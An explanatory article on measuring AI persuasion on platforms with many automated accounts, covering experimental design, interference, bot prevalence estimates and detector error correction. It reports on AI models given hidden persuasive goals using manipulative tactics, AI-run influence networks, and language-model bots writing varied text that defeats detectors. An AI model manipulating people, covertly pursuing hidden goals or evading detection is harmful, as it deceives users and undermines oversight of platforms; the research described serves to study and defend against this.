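# Measuring AI persuasion on platforms full of automated accounts

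## What is being measured when an AI's influence is tested on a live platform?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. The most relevant systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text and can hold a conversation. In recent years, researchers have run large experiments to test whether a model can change a person's opinion on a political question by talking with them. It usually does, at least for a while. Most of these experiments took place in online surveys, where each participant talked with one AI and nobody else.

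On a social network or discussion forum, people read and answer one another, and a ranking algorithm chooses much of what they see. Some of the accounts they meet are automated, meaning that software produces all or most of the posts, whether or not the account discloses this. Governments, platforms and AI developers want to know how much influence an AI has there, but the question can be understood in several ways, which can lead to quite different numerical answers.

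### Experiments and potential outcomes

An invented forum has 10,000 accounts, 7,000 run by people and 3,000 by software. This split is chosen for easy arithmetic, since the share of automated accounts on real platforms is hard to establish. A ballot measure is coming up, and an evaluator wants to test an AI that argues for it (the "evaluated AI"). Each person has a support score from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support). "Background exposure" is the persuasive material that people see from other automated accounts, whether or not the experiment takes place. For now, we assume that the evaluator can tell the human accounts from the automated ones.

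In a randomised experiment, chance decides who talks with the AI. If people chose for themselves, comparing those who talked with it and those who did not would mislead, because people who seek out a political conversation probably differ from those who avoid one. The evaluator's software in effect tosses a coin to assign each person to the treatment group, which meets the AI, or the control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the AI, apart from some chance variation.

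Statisticians define the AI's effect on a person using potential outcomes. For a person *i*, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) is the score that person would have after meeting the AI, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) is the score without it. The effect is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe both scores, since the person either met the AI or did not. Randomisation lets researchers estimate the average effect with the difference in means, which is the average outcome of the treated minus the average outcome of the controls. If the treated average 57 and the controls 54, the estimate is 3 points.

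The notation Y<sub>i</sub>(1) implicitly assumes that a person's score depends only on their own assignment. The statistician Donald Rubin named this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It requires that there is no interference between people and only one version of each treatment.

Interference means that one unit's outcome depends on the treatment given to other units. Say Ana is in the treatment group, finds the AI convincing, and repeats its best argument in a thread that Ben, a control, reads. Ben's score no longer measures what he would have thought on a forum without the AI. In principle, his outcome now depends on the full list of who met the AI. For 7,000 people there are 2<sup>7000</sup> possible lists, and researchers observe outcomes under only one of them in an experiment.

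The second part is harder to notice when it fails. One treated person sees the AI's reply at the top of a thread, while another finds it beneath forty replies from other automated accounts. Both count as treated, so the estimate averages over whatever mix of these experiences occurred that week.

### What controlled conversations have found

Online surveys come close to satisfying the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which requires that one participant's treatment not affect another's outcome and that everyone assigned to a treatment receive the same version of it. The participants are mostly strangers who never meet, and they all reach the AI through the same chat window. The surveys provide strong evidence about AI persuasion under those conditions.

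*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, is the largest study and reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to the controls. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. The models compared in both formats were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message. A month later, between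 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues published a companion study on real elections in *Nature* the same month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support moved about 2 to 3 points out of 100 toward the model's candidate, and more among that candidate's opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

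The same team found double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbot may have had little to add about Trump and Harris because Americans had already heard nearly everything about them, whereas psychedelics policy was new to most voters. Later experiments on national elections in Canada and Poland are a reason for caution about this explanation, since chatbots there moved opponents by around 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Nobody randomised what participants had heard beforehand, so the study cannot show whether prior exposure explains the difference.

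It was unclear whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders until Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them directly across 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, which suggests that its advantage comes largely from the volume of information it can deliver. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's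 effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, they told the model, Gemini 3 Pro, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to make up information or deceive anyone. In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second, yet the two conditions often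 did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds.

Oddly, in the health studies, people who talked with the model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their belief than people in the comparison group. The likely reason is that the comparison group was also exposed to persuasion, since its members read a set of cards that favoured one option over the other. The health cards took the form of user reviews, and Akbulut and colleagues found them more effective than the cards in the other two domains. The AI may therefore have looked weak on health partly because the cards were persuasive. The two Hackenburg studies compare AI with no persuasion on the issue, while the DeepMind studies compare it with one-sided written material. On a live platform, the comparison group sees whatever other accounts post, and the evaluator does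 not choose that content.

### From one conversation to a population

A ten-point effect per conversation does not mean public opinion will move ten points, because people have to have the conversation first, and most political messages reach only a fraction of their intended audience.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it or does not. In two survey experiments (N = 10,417), chatbots and campaign videos did about equally well at the second step, acceptance. In the first experiment, both immediately raised support for offering in-state college tuition to undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

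The researchers then estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the price of one exposure by the probability that it wins a supporter. Campaign practitioners told them that a thousand showings of an unskippable YouTube advertisement cost about $50, or 5 cents each. Few people watch an advertisement at home as attentively as a paid survey participant does, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest, which reduces the survey effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, a probability of 0.0005, and gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

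The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. Assuming the full 5-point effect, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Offering participants a dollar lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting on Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, lowered it to $48.

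AI looks cheaper on these figures because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to a hundredth and left the chatbot's unchanged, an imbalance they acknowledge. If the advertisement kept 14 percent of its effect, the median expert's estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If both effects were reduced by any equal proportion, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much per persuaded voter, because the two have equal effects in the survey but the chatbot costs far more per exposure. Discounting the chatbot's effect somewhat less is reasonable, since a person who types answers to a chatbot has clearly received the message, while an advertisement may play with nobody watching. But nobody knows how much less, and which of the two is cheaper depends on that.

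The number of people who respond is at least as important as the price. Of 8,253 users who saw the invitation that offered a dollar, 73 (less than one percent) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. Even if each of those conversations had the full 5-point effect, the average effect over everyone who saw the invitation would be about 0.04 points.

Newer models have changed the second step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in experiments with 19,145 participants, that four models available in August 2025 raised support on the immigration question by an average of 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. The first step is as hard as it was, at least for a chatbot that people have to seek out. An automated account on a forum can post in threads that people are already reading, and the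 2025 cost study by Chen and colleagues leaves open the possibility that flooding social media with AI content is the cheaper method. But a comment read in passing is closer to a written message than to a nine-minute dialogue, so the per-conversation effects from surveys may not carry over to it.

The net effect of an AI conversation also depends on what it displaces. Someone who spends fifteen minutes with a chatbot would otherwise have spent them on something else, perhaps with another persuader. In the canvasser experiment, the AI moved attitudes by about 12.8 points relative to a non-political chat, 5.9 more than the canvassers' 6.9. A campaign that uses the AI to reach people whom no one would otherwise have contacted therefore gains the full 12.8 points, but one that uses it to replace canvassers who would have reached the same people gains only 5.9. Hackenburg and colleagues include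 the extent of such displacement among the things researchers must learn before they can estimate a net effect on society from per-conversation effects.

### Six effects and the questions they answer

Reach, displacement and interference all change what an estimate refers to, and the forum example lets us separate them. Both the forum and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose average support for the measure would be 50 without any automated persuasion. The 3,000 automated accounts mostly favour the measure, and when they post as usual the average is 54. If the evaluated AI then talks with only one person, that person's expected score rises from 54 to 57. If it talks with everyone except one person, that person's expected score still rises to 56, because they pick up the AI's arguments from the others. If it talks with everyone, the average rises to 58. On a version of the forum with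 no background exposure, one conversation with the AI would raise a person's expected score from 50 to 56.

| Effect | Comparison | In the forum | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | A person's score with and without the AI, with everyone else's treatment held fixed | 57 − 54 = 3 if no one else is treated; 58 − 56 = 2 if everyone else is | Do people who talk with this AI need a warning? |
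| Spillover effect | An untreated person's score when the others are treated and when they are not | 56 − 54 = 2 | Does refusing to talk with the AI protect anyone? |
| Total effect | Everyone treated and no one treated | 58 − 54 = 4 | What would full deployment do to the vote? |
| First-exposure effect | With and without the AI, for someone with no background exposure | 56 − 50 = 6 | How persuasive is this model compared with another? |
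| Added-exposure effect | With and without the AI, for someone with the usual background exposure | 57 − 54 = 3 | What changes if the platform admits this AI? |
| Removal effect | The platform as it stands and the same platform without automated persuasion | 54 − 50 = 4 | What would a successful ban on automated persuasion achieve? |

The total effect of 4 points is the sum of a spillover effect of 2, which a person receives from everyone else's treatment, and a direct effect of 2, which the person's own conversation then adds. An ordinary experiment does not recover that total. Suppose the evaluator treats half of the people, and scores rise in proportion to the treated share (the fraction of a community assigned to treatment). The treated would average 57.5 and the controls 55. The difference of 2.5 points is the correct direct effect when half of the others are treated, but it is more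 than a third smaller than the total effect of full deployment.

First-exposure and added-exposure effects are both direct effects, measured against different backgrounds. In the forum, the AI's effect is half as large on people who have already met its arguments elsewhere. On a real platform, the existing accounts could instead make the effect larger, because repetition might make people more receptive, or because those accounts might oppose the measure and leave the AI more to rebut. One-to-one surveys come closer to measuring the first-exposure effect, since nothing competes with the AI during the session, but they don't measure it exactly because participants are already influenced by what they have read online that month. A developer can reasonably use such a survey to find out whether a new model is more persuasive than the last. A platform deciding whether to admit one more automated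 account needs the added-exposure effect, which a survey could overstate by a factor of two or more.

The removal effect is the easiest to miscalculate, because adding up the estimated effects of individual automated accounts can give the wrong answer. If the 3,000 accounts make much the same case, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, since people still hear the argument from the other 2,999, but removing all of them changes average support by 4 points. A legislator who saw 3,000 separate tests, each with a result close to zero, might wrongly conclude that a ban was pointless. People would also change their own posts if the automated accounts vanished, and no test of a single account can show that.

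### Why little evidence of large effects settles little

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments as effectively as content written by people. There are also documented cases of actors using AI to manipulate people outside experiments, but the practice does not yet appear to be widespread.

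How reassuring it is that no large effect has been found depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. Few researchers have tried to measure such an effect on a live platform, and the best-known attempt, by a University of Zurich team on Reddit, ended in a dispute over consent. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that automated persuasion is shifting opinion substantially on some platform. If a test would detect such a shift 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 10 percent. If the test has the same false alarm rate but would detect a real shift only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 46 percent.

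Adding participants can help when a test is too small to reliably detect an effect, but it doesn't remove bias. If people in the control group have seen the same arguments from other automated accounts, or from friends in the treatment group, the difference between the groups shrinks even though the AI is no less persuasive. Recruiting ten times as many people would give a more precise estimate of that smaller difference, which would make the evaluator more confident in an incorrect result.

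## How much of what people see online comes from automated accounts?

The amount of background exposure affects how badly it distorts a test. Published estimates of automation on social media range from about 1 percent to 66 percent, partly because researchers have counted different things.

### Accounts, posts, views and persuasive messages

On the invented forum, 3,000 of the 10,000 accounts are automated. Suppose each automated account posts ten times a day and each person posts twice. An automated post gets 5 views and a person's post gets 50, but automated accounts write about the ballot measure far more often than people do. The table covers one day and counts only views by people.

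| Quantity | Automated accounts | People | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Posts | 30,000 | 14,000 | 68% |
| Views | 150,000 | 700,000 | 18% |
| Views of posts that argue about the measure | 21,000 | 14,000 | 60% |

Multiplying the rows gives the number of persuasive messages that people see from automated accounts: 3,000 accounts × 10 posts per account × 5 views per post × 0.14 (the fraction of those views that go to persuasive posts) = 21,000. An error in any factor carries through to the result.

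An experiment on persuasion needs the figure in the last row for each person. The average person on the forum sees three persuasive messages a day from automated accounts, but perhaps the 1,000 people who follow the political threads see 21 each and the other 6,000 see none. The evaluated AI's message would then be the 22nd automated argument of the day for the first group and the first for the second group. Its effect on the two groups could be quite different, and an evaluator who knew only that 30 percent of accounts were automated couldn't predict either effect.

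Studies of Twitter, now called X, show that a small number of busy accounts can produce a large share of posts. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active accounts were bots. Pew Research Center (2018) found that suspected bots had posted 66 percent of the tweeted links to popular news and current-events sites, and that 500 very active ones had posted 22 percent. The two studies covered different parts of Twitter, so one figure can't be converted into the other. The 66 percent is also not an estimate of exposure, because a posted link may reach nobody.

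### Estimates for X, Reddit and Facebook

A common figure for the share of users on X that are bots is about 20 percent. It comes from *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025), which combined seven collections of tweets on subjects ranging from the coronavirus and the 2020 American election to the film *Captain Marvel*. The collections held about 5 billion tweets by 200 million users, and a machine-learning classifier called BotHunter labelled each user as bot or human. The 20 percent is an average, and in the American election data the classifier labelled 43 percent of users as bots.

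The 20 percent is a share of accounts, although Ng and Carley call it a share of "chatter" in their abstract, and Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) repeat it as a share of conversations in *When Nobody Around Is Real*. If the bots posted more often than people did, they produced more than 20 percent of the tweets. The sample leaves out everyone who read about these events without posting. It is also old, since the 2019 Canadian and 2020 American elections came well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so probably few of these bots could hold a conversation.

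A newer figure for X comes from Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports Cyabra's claim that, in the 2026 race for governor of Georgia, as many as one in four replies came from accounts it classified as inauthentic during periods that included debate week. This is a peak share of replies, so it is not comparable with Ng and Carley's average share of users. An inauthentic account can also be run by a person using a false identity, and Cyabra did not find out who ran the accounts. The company also has a commercial interest in high numbers, which is a reason to see its error rates before relying on the claim.

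Reddit's long comments make it possible to examine the text instead of the account. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments posted in 51 large communities from January 2022 to December 2024. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, compares the probability that a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. Machine-written text tends to be more probable than its altered versions by a characteristic margin. The method is unreliable on short texts, so they scored only the 9 million comments that had at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They counted a comment as machine-generated only if the detector put the probability at 99 percent or more.

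The highest monthly share of machine-generated comments in any community was 8.46 percent, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The peak was 6.33 percent in r/askscience and 1.28 percent in r/politics, where persuasion is most likely to matter. About 2 percent of active users produced all the machine-generated comments. Sun and colleagues had earlier run a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts and estimated a share of about 2.5 percent for the platform.

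La Cava and colleagues' figures are probably too low. Lowering the detector's threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubles the estimate, and about three-quarters of the comments were too short to score. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem. Very few comments from before ChatGPT can be machine-generated, so any flagged in that period are probably false alarms, and the first measurable increase came in the month of ChatGPT's release. In r/teenagers, however, the detector was already flagging comments earlier in 2022. Many of these were repetitive and unpunctuated, so the record figure for that community may have little to do with chatbots.

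Machine-generated text does not always come from an automated account. The detector flagged only 10 to 40 percent of the comments by the users in question, many of whom are probably people who sometimes paste in a chatbot's answer. Readers do not seem to scroll past machine-generated comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of human and machine-generated comments in 102 combinations of community and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and in 25 of those the machine-generated comments scored higher, including in r/politics in August and October 2024. However, scores do not measure how many people saw a comment, and the comparison did not adjust for topic or the commenter's popularity.

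Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily active users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. Fake accounts overlap only partly with automated ones. Under the definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a personal profile for a pet or a business is fake, but a real person who lets software write their posts would not obviously count.

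Meta's removal totals are far larger and less informative. Meta gave the UK Parliament quarterly totals of between 687 million and 1.4 billion in its evidence. These totals depend on how many accounts spammers try to open, and Meta often detects such accounts within minutes, before they can have reached many people. Meta also says that it found 99.9 percent of the accounts it acted on in late 2025 before any user reported them. That percentage doesn't measure how many fake accounts went undetected, because it covers only the accounts Meta acted on.

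Some newer services are built around automated accounts. Yu and colleagues studied Social.AI, an app on which AI agents play the part of a user's followers and answer every post. By design, close to 100 percent of what a person reads on the app is automated. Measuring that share on ordinary platforms would require a record of which posts appeared on each person's screen and a reliable label for each author. The platforms have the record, but nobody has fully reliable labels.

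### AI-run influence networks

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to open and run thousands of fake accounts. IntelEye, an Israeli company, bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were operational. Its co-founder described the project as defensive research and said the agents' comments had not been very successful in boosting engagement.

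The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta removed an Iran-based operation that used AI to post about American politics and had just 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), though some of those followers may have been fake. The same week, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them focused on posting against AI data centres, the campaign that drew attention to the farm, according to Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). The farm had more than 5,000 times as many accounts as the Iranian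 network, but the Iranian network may well have shown political messages to more people.

Investigators can describe only the networks they find. These cases show that thousands of AI-run accounts exist, but they can't be used to estimate such accounts' share of posts or views on any platform.

### Why detection has become harder

Older detectors relied heavily on how an account behaves. The widely used Botometer computes more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, including its followers, the timing of its posts and the emotions they express, and combines them into a score from 1 (likely human) to 5 (likely bot). *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) applied Botometer to 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation and obtained scores for 66.9 percent of them. Most of the others were suspended or no longer existed.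 Bots are probably more common among suspended accounts, so leaving those accounts out probably understates the share of bots. If a tenth of the scored accounts were bots, the share in the whole set could be anywhere from 7 percent (if none of the missing accounts were bots) to 40 percent (if all of them were). Researchers also disagree about which score should mark an account as a bot, and earlier studies used cut-offs from 2.5 to 4.

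*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that have weakened bot-detection tools. Bots now use language models to write varied, human-sounding text instead of repeating slogans and strings of hashtags. Platforms have also restricted access to data about accounts and their connections, so researchers often have only the text of posts, most of which are short.

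Trokhymovych and colleagues tested how well detectors can identify AI-written messages from the text alone. They had a language model write a description of each of 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, based on the user's past messages. A model then replied to a thread the user had taken part in, imitating the user's style and matching the length of the real message. The researchers ran detectors on the real and imitated messages and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI message above a randomly chosen human one. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

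Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70, while the best classifier trained on the imitations scored 0.97. The researchers then tested the trained classifiers on tweets from real AI-powered bots, which an earlier team had identified from messages that gave them away. The best score there was 0.72. Fast-DetectGPT, the method behind the Reddit estimate, scored 0.68 on the imitations and 0.54 on the real bots, barely better than guessing. La Cava and colleagues' results for long comments may still hold, since the messages in the imitation test averaged only about 150 characters, but the method would be of little use on the short comments they left out.

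A fall like the one from 0.97 to 0.72 is expected when bots vary so much. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) found that bots in different datasets use their posts for substantially different purposes. A detector's published accuracy therefore applies to the bots in its test data, which may differ from those on a platform this month.

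### How well people recognise automated accounts

Asking people which accounts are automated works no better. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, set up a discussion on Mastodon, an open-source social network, between human participants and bots that ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude. The bots had ten different personas. Participants knew that both bots and people were present, but not in what proportion. After each of three rounds, the researchers asked them which accounts were which, and they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin for each account. A bot's persona affected the answers considerably more than its language model did.

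Interacting with the accounts does not seem to have made bots easier or harder to identify. In a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants saw only fixed posts and had to pick out those written by bots. Their accuracy was again 42 percent, and they mistook 49 percent of the bots' posts for human ones. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones are unlikely to be easier to spot.

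People nevertheless believe that bots are common. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Indiana University asked participants what share of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9 percent. After participants tried to sort 20 profiles into bots and people, without learning whether they were right, their average estimate rose to 37.8 percent. The study had no control group, so part of the rise could come from asking the same question twice. Participants' initial confidence explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their accuracy.

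Yan and colleagues call these answers overestimates because the answers exceed every published figure available for comparison: 5 percent spam or false accounts in Twitter's annual report for 2021, Varol and colleagues' 9 to 15 percent, and Elon Musk's 20 percent. Twitter and Musk both had financial interests in the number, and all three estimates predate the spread of language models, so a guess of 32 percent may be less wrong today than it was. But an evaluator could not use such guesses to measure background exposure, since a few ambiguous profiles are enough to change them. Some people also dismiss accounts they disagree with as bots, so their errors can depend on their politics. Bot detectors can learn these errors, since people often label their training data.

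### Correcting an estimate for detector errors

A detector's errors distort an estimate of prevalence in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the fraction of automated accounts that the detector flags, and specificity is the fraction of human accounts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of accounts flagged is then

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

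Take 10,000 accounts of which 1,000, or 10 percent, are automated, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. It flags 800 of the automated accounts and 900 of the 9,000 people, for an apparent share of 17 percent. Fewer than half of the flagged accounts (800 of 1,700, or 47 percent) are automated. Estimating an AI's effect on people from labels this uncertain requires methods of its own, but the overall share is easy to correct by solving the equation for it:

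true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. With the numbers above, it turns 17 percent back into 10.

With these error rates, a detector overstates the share of automated accounts when the true share is below one-third and understates it when the true share is above one-third. If BotHunter had the same error rates, Ng and Carley's average of 20 percent would correspond to a true share of about 14 percent, and their 43 percent for the American election to about 47 percent. Mistaking passionate partisans for bots could explain the whole rise from 20 to 43 percent only if BotHunter flagged 37 percent of human users in the election data instead of 10 percent, which is possible but would be a very large failure.

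When automation is rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the detector's specificity, the share of human comments it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that La Cava and colleagues' detector catches half of all machine-generated comments. If it never flags a human comment, the peak of 1.28 percent in r/politics implies a true share of about 2.6 percent. If it flags one human comment in a hundred, an excellent error rate for most purposes, the true share was about 0.6 percent, less than a quarter as large.

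The correction is therefore only as accurate as the error rates used in it, which must be measured on the same kind of accounts and posts as the estimate. Researchers can measure specificity reasonably well on text from before late 2022, although people may have adopted some of chatbots' style since then, which would make false alarms more common now. To measure sensitivity, they can plant messages they know are AI-generated. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, tested several detectors on them, and combined the scores of individual messages by user, period and topic to look for campaigns. The method showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 American presidential election.

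Such a trend can be more trustworthy than the level at any one time, because a constant rate of false alarms raises the early and late figures by nearly the same amount. If language models become harder to detect over the same period, the detector catches a smaller share of their output, and the true increase is larger than the measured one. Researchers can plant their own AI-written messages to test how many the detector catches, but this cannot fully settle how much larger the true increase is, because the operators of real accounts may use a different model from the one the researchers chose.

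## What do other automated accounts do to the comparison?

How far automated accounts distort an experiment depends on where they enter it, so an evaluator could not work out the distortion from even a perfect count of them. They can persuade people in both groups before the evaluated AI does. They can end up in the sample as though they were people, or add to the likes and votes that the evaluator counts as outcomes. They can also change what they post in response to the evaluated AI. Depending on the route, this contamination can shrink the estimated effect, inflate it, or make a persuasive AI appear to move people away from the position it argues for.

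### When the control group has already heard the argument

Suppose that each persuasive message moves opinion half as far as the one before it. A formula with this property is

shift = 6 × (1 − 0.5<sup>k</sup>) points,

where *k* is the number of messages a person has seen for one side. The formula is invented, and its numbers are unrelated to the effects assumed earlier for the forum.

| Messages seen | Total shift | Added by the last message |
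|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 0.375 |

Suppose that everyone on a platform sees two messages from other automated accounts, and that the treatment group also sees one from the evaluated AI. The control group moves 4.5 points and the treatment group moves 5.25, so the difference in means is 0.75.

The randomisation and arithmetic are sound, and 0.75 points is the correct added-exposure effect. But a developer who wants the first-exposure effect needs a different figure, 3 points, which is four times as large. The measured effect is also the wrong figure for a legislator considering a ban, since removing the two background messages would move opinion by 4.5 points, six times as much.

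The evaluator cannot tell from the estimate alone which situation they are in. A much weaker model, whose messages could never move anyone more than 1.5 points in total, would also produce a difference of 0.75 on a platform with no background exposure. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to measure what people have already seen, or randomise it. Smaller effects also take more participants to detect. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.75 points takes 16 times as many people as detecting 3.

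Average exposure is a poor substitute for a record of what each person saw. On the forum, the 1,000 people who follow political threads might see 21 automated arguments a day and the other 6,000 none, for an average of three. Under the formula, a message from the evaluated AI would move the 6,000 by 3 points each and the 1,000 by practically nothing, for an average of about 2.6 points. An analyst who knew only that people saw an average of three automated arguments would predict 0.375 points, about a seventh of the true figure.

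Exposure to real campaigns can be even more concentrated. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content. The analysis detected no effect on opinions or turnout. If each additional message has less effect than the one before, a campaign like that sends most of its messages to people whom one more will hardly influence, and a test that recruits mainly from the same 1 percent will detect almost no effect.

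### When some of the subjects are not people

An evaluator who can't reliably tell accounts apart will assign some automated accounts to treatment and some to control. If *q* is the automated share of the sample, then

measured effect = (1 − *q*) × effect on people + *q* × effect on automated accounts.

If 30 percent of the sample is automated and does not react to the AI, a 0.75-point effect on people becomes an average effect of 0.525 points across the sample (0.7 × 0.75). Randomisation does not prevent this, because it puts the same proportion of automated accounts in each group. Detecting the smaller effect takes about twice as many accounts, since 1/0.7² is about 2.04. With a standard deviation of 20 points and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would need about 11,200 accounts per group if all of them were people, and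 about 22,800 if 30 percent were automated.

Dilution shifts the estimate in a known direction, but automated accounts may also change their survey answers or posts when the evaluated AI addresses them, which could shift it either way. If their operators have set them up to contradict anyone who supports the ballot measure, their recorded scores might fall. An average fall of 1.75 points would exactly cancel the effect on people, and a fall of 3 points would make the estimate −0.375, so the AI would seem to reduce support. If the automated accounts were agreeable chatbots whose scores rose by 5 points, the estimate would be about 2, almost three times the true effect on people.

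Some evidence suggests that language models do not change their stated opinions the way people do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers asked 391 people for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs, showed them three messages from peers, and asked again. They then gave language models the same task, each time with a profile of one participant that included the person's initial stance, demographics and personality. People's views changed little overall, moving slightly toward the middle on average, and the models struggled to reproduce these changes.

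An automated account's reaction also depends on instructions that the evaluator never sees. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired participants wrote descriptions, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. During the first 20 rounds, people adopted their partners' expressions substantially more than the agents did. When the researchers instructed the agents to keep more firmly to their own wording, final agreement in the group was 9.6 percent lower than without that instruction. An operator could add a similar sentence to an account's prompt to make it stubborn or compliant, so an evaluator can't safely assume that the automated part of a sample contributes zero.

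### When automated accounts supply the outcome

Surveying the users of a live platform is slow, and many will not answer. Likes, votes and replies are easier to collect, but automated accounts can produce them too.

Suppose people give each of the evaluated AI's posts 20 likes and comparable posts without it 10. If automated accounts add 30 likes to every post, the totals are 50 and 40. The difference is still 10 likes, but the percentage increase falls from 100 to 25. If the automated accounts favour the AI's side and add 30 likes to its posts but only 10 to the others, the difference triples to 30. On a site that subtracts downvotes from upvotes, ten automated downvotes on each of the AI's posts would erase the original 10-point difference.

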